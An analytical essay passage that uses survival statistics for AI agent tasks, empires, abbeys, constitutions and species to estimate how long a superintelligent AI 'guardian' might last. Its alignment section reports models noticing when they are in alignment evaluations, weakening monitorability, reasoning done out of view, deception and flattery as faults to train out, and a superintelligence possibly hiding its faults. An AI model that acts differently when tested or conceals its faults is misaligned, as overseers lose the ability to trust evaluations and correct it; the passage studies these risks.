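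Researchers have applied survival statistics to AI, though to tasks rather than institutions. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and measured each task's length by how long a person needed to do it. Ord found that the agents' success rates fitted a constant hazard for each minute of human working time. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

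Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them ruins the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. A constant hazard rate fit the data only roughly. The best agent in the data had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks. At a constant hazard rate, it would have had an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, but METR estimated that it reached 80% on 15-minute tasks.

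Gus Hamilton then reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, describes how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because k was clearly below 1 for every model. The table shows the difference k makes, assuming that humans and agents both succeed half the time at some standard task length.

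| Length of task | Constant hazard | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the standard length | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Standard length | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the standard length | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the standard length | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The times in these figures are how long a person would need for each task, and an agent may take much more or much less. An agent that fails a task also still exists and can start the next one a moment later. The figures therefore don't measure an AI's lifespan. If they did, a one-hour half-life would give a guardian about one chance in 17 million of lasting a day.

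The hazard could fall even if AI systems don't grow safer with age. Ord had pointed out that some tasks are probably easier per minute than others, and mixing them would make the overall hazard fall, as it did in the mixed group of companies and abbeys. Over the years, AI systems improved almost entirely through a lower hazard at every point in a task, with little change in k.

Ord's explanation of why agents fail might also apply to a guardian. A guardian would take so many steps that, if every mistake were fatal, no realistic error rate per step would be low enough for it to last. Its chances would depend on how many of its mistakes it or someone else could notice and undo.

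### Alignment in late 2026

Forethought's case relies on training that keeps working in new situations and on tests that reveal an AI's real aims. Current training and tests fall short of this. Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape a model's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A guardian with that weakness might behave badly in an emergency its builders hadn't rehearsed, even if it had behaved well in every rehearsal.

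Lindsey's team has also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how these models work, towards research that might help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their reasoning. Reading an AI's goals directly from its internal computations, as Finnveden and colleagues hope testers will do, is still some way off, though the team's change of plan doesn't show that full understanding is impossible.

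The UK AI Security Institute reports similar trouble in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its tests, a new model usually considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than expected.

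Tests become misleading when a model can tell them apart from real work. A model that suspects it is being tested can't necessarily do this, because it may be just as suspicious during real work, and it would then have the same reason to behave well there. To measure this ability, researchers would have to compare the model's suspicions in tests with those in ordinary use.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, out of a model. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If AIs can do this now, the builders of a guardian might have far better methods than anyone has today.

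These results, good and bad, are weak evidence about a mature superintelligence. It might have a different design, and its builders might spend decades testing it, whereas companies now release new models every few months. Judging it by today's failures would then be too pessimistic. But a superintelligence could also hide its faults better, and its work would be harder for people to check. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

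Developers also usually replace current models within a few years, which is too soon for slow drift to show. The automated researchers succeeded with faults that public benchmarks already measured. But nobody has a benchmark for how an AI's values change over 200 years of work, and a simulation of those years would have to include discoveries that nobody has made yet.

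## How far can human lifespans be extrapolated?

Nobody can test a guardian over thousands of years in advance, so any forecast that long has to extend a curve beyond the data. The plausible curves roughly agree over the next two centuries, but over 10,000 years they differ by a factor of more than a billion billion.

### Beyond the end of the data

Suppose a state has already lasted 1,000 years. If it has the constant hazard that Arbesman found for empires, with a mean lifespan of 220 years, its chance of lasting another 10,000 years is e^(−10,000/220), or about 2 in 10^20. Under the median Lindy rule, the median time remaining always equals the present age, and the chance of reaching a later age is the present age divided by the later one. The state's chance of lasting another 10,000 years is then 1,000 / 11,000, or 9%, and its chance of lasting another million is 0.1%.

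The table adds three other models. In the mixed group, 1% of states have a hazard of only 0.01% a year and the rest are like Ciliberti's empires.

| Model, for a state aged 1,000 | Another 200 years | Another 10,000 years | Another million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, mean 220 years | 40% | 2 in 10^20 | practically none |
| Constant hazard, mean 298 years | 51% | 3 in 10^15 | practically none |
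| Mixed group, 1% very durable | 61% | 8% | practically none |
| Lindy rule for the mean | 69% | 0.8% | 1 in a million |
| Lindy rule for the median | 83% | 9% | 0.1% |

Centuries of data are barely enough to distinguish some of these models. If 1% of Ciliberti's 168 empires (one or two of them) were very durable, the survival curve would move by at most one percentage point. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a list that size needs a gap of about ten points to detect a difference. Yet the same change would raise a 1,000-year-old state's chance of lasting another 10,000 years from 3 in 10^15 to 8%.

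The oldest cases don't settle the matter either. If the hazard were constant and the mean lifespan were 298 years, about six of the 168 empires would be expected to last 1,000 years, and Ciliberti names four or five. Probably none would last 2,000 years, but Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, both on the list, came close to that or reached it. If both dates are right, the true curve may well have a fatter tail than a constant hazard allows. But Kemp left Elam out of MOROS as too uncertain, and the Pandyas spent long periods under other dynasties. So the shape of the far tail depends partly on whether historians count two doubtful histories as continuous. There are no cases beyond 5,000 years, because the first states are only about that old.

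Small errors in the hazard also grow enormously over long extrapolations. Kemp's BBC article cites an average lifespan of 201 years for states in a database of historical crises. NZCity's *Why do societies collapse and what does it mean for us?* (2025) reports Kemp's own average of 326 years for states through much of history. If the hazard is constant, these averages imply a 37% and a 54% chance of lasting 200 years. Over 10,000 years both chances are negligible, but the second is almost 200 million times the first.

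Ord warns against the opposite error of trusting the Lindy rule too far. The median version's infinite mean comes entirely from lifespans far longer than any on record. Some new phenomenon could cut those lifespans short without leaving any sign in today's data. Ord thinks it safer to use the rule to estimate the median time remaining than to estimate extreme cases, since the effect may hold only within a certain range of ages.

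### How little evidence there is

A forecast of a million years needs evidence that the yearly chance of failure is very low. Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the chance of failure in each trial is below about 3/n. If that chance is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly chance of failure is below one in a million therefore takes about three million institution-years without a failure.

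Ciliberti's empires lasted a combined total of about 50,000 years, and the 150 abbey foundations about 69,000. MOROS lists over 440 states, which would add roughly 143,000 years at Kemp's average of 326 years each. Even with some states counted more than once, the total is about 262,000 years, less than a tenth of what the rule requires. The record also includes failures, since most of these institutions ended. The estimated hazard is about 1,800 times too high for the abbeys and 3,400 times too high for the empires.

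A sole guardian would provide only one institution-year of evidence each year. After 200 years without a failure, the rule of three would put its hazard below 1.5% a year, which still allows a half-life as short as 46 years. A thousand separate guardians could provide three million institution-years in 3,000 years, but none of them would be a sole guardian.

The chance of failure we infer from a clean record also depends on what we assumed before it began. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start, which makes the chance of failure in the next year 1/(n + 2) after n clean years, or about 0.5% after 200. Another standard starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives about 0.25%.

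*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, treats such conflicts between supposedly neutral assumptions as a reason to use all the information we have. It also warns that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire in later calculations. A planner who treated the 1.5% bound as an estimate would give the 200-year-old guardian only a 5% chance of lasting another 200 years, while Laplace's rule gives it 50%. The planner might then rush to replace a guardian that was working well, and replacement has its own dangers.

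Humanity's own survival shows how low a risk can be established from a very long record without failure. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. From this, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Even the two million years of the genus *Homo* only lower the probable limit to one in 870,000.

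A species can count its years only if it has survived, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this biases the result. In their simplest model, it changes the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction had been very likely, the few species that survived would have had to develop science early, so they would look back on a short history. The bias should be even smaller for a guardian, because people could keep records from its first day.

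Their method doesn't require a list of causes, so the limit covers unidentified natural dangers too. But they say it gives no similar guarantee about nuclear or biological warfare, because it covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced. Similarly, 300 quiet years under a guardian would be poor evidence about a weapon invented in year 301.

### Linked endings and missing states

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but states often fall together. Kemp notes that 1177 BC is only a rough date for the end of the Bronze Age network of states, which collapsed over decades. If Ciliberti's empires had fallen in groups of about five, they would give about as much information as 34 independent cases, and the margin of error on their mean lifespan would grow from about 15% to 34%.

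The endings of states are also linked because one state often ends when another annexes it. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model of Old World states in which growing neighbours annex 70% of states and the other 30% collapse from internal pressures. The largest empires all collapse internally, since few rivals are strong enough to invade them, and they don't last as long as their size might suggest. That is discouraging for a singleton, but the model assumes that the same internal pressures act on every farming state and doesn't test whether this theory of collapse is true.

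Most of the states that ever existed are missing from the data. Taagepera estimates that the effective number of separate political entities, a count that gives more weight to those with larger areas, fell from close to a million to 24 over 5,000 years. MOROS has a few hundred entries and leaves out city-states. The data also have survivorship bias, because short-lived states leave fewer records.

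If every empire had the same constant risk of ending each year, and its chance of being recorded was proportional to its lifespan, the average recorded lifespan would be twice the true one. But very short-lived empires would also be scarce in the record, and Ciliberti's list has no obvious shortage of them, so the real bias is probably smaller. The preference for large states may lower the recorded average. NZCity reports an average of only 155 years for Kemp's "mega-empires", which covered more than a million square kilometres.

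Even a very long record can go out of date. According to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, about two in every 10,000 vertebrate species died out per century over the last two million years, before humans sped up the losses. At that rate, a species has a 98% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But about 543 vertebrate species have died out since 1900, and if those now close to extinction also die out by 2050, the rate since 1900 will be 117 times the old one. At the new rate, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier extinctions, a species has less than a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

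A guardian would also be the first of its kind, and new technologies can fail in ways that older ones didn't. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 because repeatedly pressurising the cabin had cracked the metal. Earlier airliners had flown lower, which put much less strain on their cabins, so their safety record gave little warning of this failure.

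### Which reference class?

Yudkowsky complained that each side in such debates picks the comparison that suits it. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek illustrates it with his own chance of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of men, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surnames, and each class may have a different survival rate.

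Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That rules out the narrowest class containing Hájek, which has him as its only member, because nobody can estimate a survival rate from one living man. For a guardian, the class of superintelligent guardians is empty, and any wider class leaves out something that might matter, such as a guardian's ability to copy itself.

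In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), Hájek argues that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, including those that don't define probability by counting cases. He thinks part of the problem disappears if we treat all probabilities as conditional. The guardian would then have one chance of lasting 200 years given that it resembles an empire, and another given that it resembles an abbey, but no unconditional chance. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell us which of those chances to act on.

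*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep errors small when someone predicts many individual outcomes at once, but can't solve the problem for one individual. A life insurer can make up for misjudging one customer with thousands of others, but the tools wouldn't help predict how long an AI guardian would last, because humanity would have only one.

The next table treats each hazard as constant and gives a reason someone might choose each class. The figure for companies comes from Daepp and colleagues.

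| Reference class | Possible reason to choose it | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | Companies will probably build the guardian | practically none | practically none |
| Constitutions | People write down its purpose in advance | 0.07% | practically none |
| Empires | It holds power over a large territory | 51% | 3 in 10^15 |
| Benedictine abbeys | Its members share a text and long training | 70% | 1 in 66 million |
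| Vertebrate species | It consists of many copies in many places | 99.96% | 98% |

Every reason in the table applies to the guardian, at least in part, so the reasons alone can't settle which row to use. We would have to know which features cause institutions to last, and the historical data mostly don't show that. Averaging the rows doesn't avoid the problem, because with equal weights, practically all of the resulting 20% or so chance of lasting 10,000 years comes from including species.

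### Three ways to use the record

Someone who trusts the outside view would start from the historical hazard and adjust it only for differences that designers can demonstrate. The best argument for this is that a historical hazard includes every cause of failure, even those that no designer has thought of. Designers are also poor judges of their own work. Few people who wrote a constitution can have expected it to last only 19 years. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, makes a modest claim of this sort, that Lindy-type reasoning can't show when a given society will collapse but can give some indication of how long societies in general survive.

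This approach works fairly well over a century or two. Over longer periods, the adjustment matters far more than the starting point, because removing 99% of a state's hazard instead of 90% raises the chance of lasting 10,000 years from slim to better than even. Historians can't say how much of the hazard a guardian's design would remove, because they have never seen it in use.

Another option is to ignore the lifespans and treat the record as a list of causes to check. After the Comet crashes, engineers tested new airliners for metal fatigue, though they had no reason to expect those aircraft to crash as often as the Comet. Similarly, how often conquest or disputed successions ended states depended on their neighbours and their century, but a designer can still ask whether either could happen to a guardian. A designer can also look at what helped states last. Kemp told the Australian broadcaster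 ABC that democracy and inclusive institutions seem to help, citing research which found that more inclusive societies were more resilient during a cold period that began in 536. A designer who doubts every figure for state lifespans could still use this as a reason to let people report the guardian's mistakes.

A list of causes gives no probability, though, and nobody can tell when it is complete. The historical list would also omit a fault shared by thousands of identical copies of an AI, because no human institution has had identical members.

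Yudkowsky's argument about drawing from a different barrel supports a more radical conclusion, that the record of human institutions is irrelevant to a designed mind. If two things have no causes of failure in common, even perfect data on one can't help predict the other. An engineer estimates how long a computer file will last from the error rates of storage devices. An argument from the guardian's design would likewise have to be judged by facts about that design.

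But people who dismiss the record can't then claim that the guardian will outlast an empire just because it is so different. Without the record, we can't tell whether it would last a million years or break down in a week. Besides, humans would build the first guardian, give it its purpose and perhaps retain some control over it, so it would be exposed to at least some of the causes that ended human institutions.

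### A mixed estimate

Nobody has to be certain which of these approaches is right. Suppose someone has 10% credence, or degree of belief, that the guardian is of a nearly unfailing kind, with a hazard of one in a million a year. The other 90% goes to the view that it is only as durable as some human institution. A nearly unfailing guardian has a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years, so the combined estimate is:

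0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × (the human institution's chance)

| If it isn't nearly unfailing, it is like | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| A listed company | 10% | 9.9% |
| A constitution | 10% | 9.9% |
| An empire | 56% | 9.9% |
| A Benedictine abbey | 73% | 9.9% |

The choice between companies and abbeys matters a great deal for Goertzel's 200-year term but makes no visible difference over 10,000 years. With 1% credence instead of 10%, every figure in the last column would be 1%, and with 50% it would be about 50%. The estimate for very long survival therefore depends on that credence, and better data on ordinary human institutions would hardly change it. Over a million years the estimate falls to 3.7%, because even a hazard of one in a million eventually adds up.

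Ord notes that in 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman studied how to value distant benefits when we don't know which constant discount rate is correct. The effective rate falls over longer horizons because the lowest rates come to dominate the average. Likewise, over a long enough period, nearly all of a guardian's chance of survival comes from the possibility that its risk of failure is the lowest of those considered, however unlikely that seemed at first.

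The guardian's service would change the credence only slowly, and the founders would have to decide long before it had changed much. Someone who began with a credence of 10%, and thought the alternative was that the guardian would fail at the same rate as empires, should raise it to about 18% after 200 years without a failure and 76% after 1,000.

Breaking the number into parts could make it less arbitrary. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that researchers solve alignment. If they do, the forecaster gives a 60% chance that the guardian's values don't drift, then a 50% chance that its copies share no fatal fault, and then a 70% chance that nothing else brings it down. Multiplying these gives about a 10% chance that the guardian lasts 10,000 years. Halving any one of the four would halve that chance, so an experiment on shared faults could change the forecast far more than data on another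 hundred empires would.

All four parts have to cover whether the guardian keeps its purpose as well as whether it survives. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the machine will almost never fail, and a 50% chance that such a machine would keep protecting people, should put 5% into the formula.
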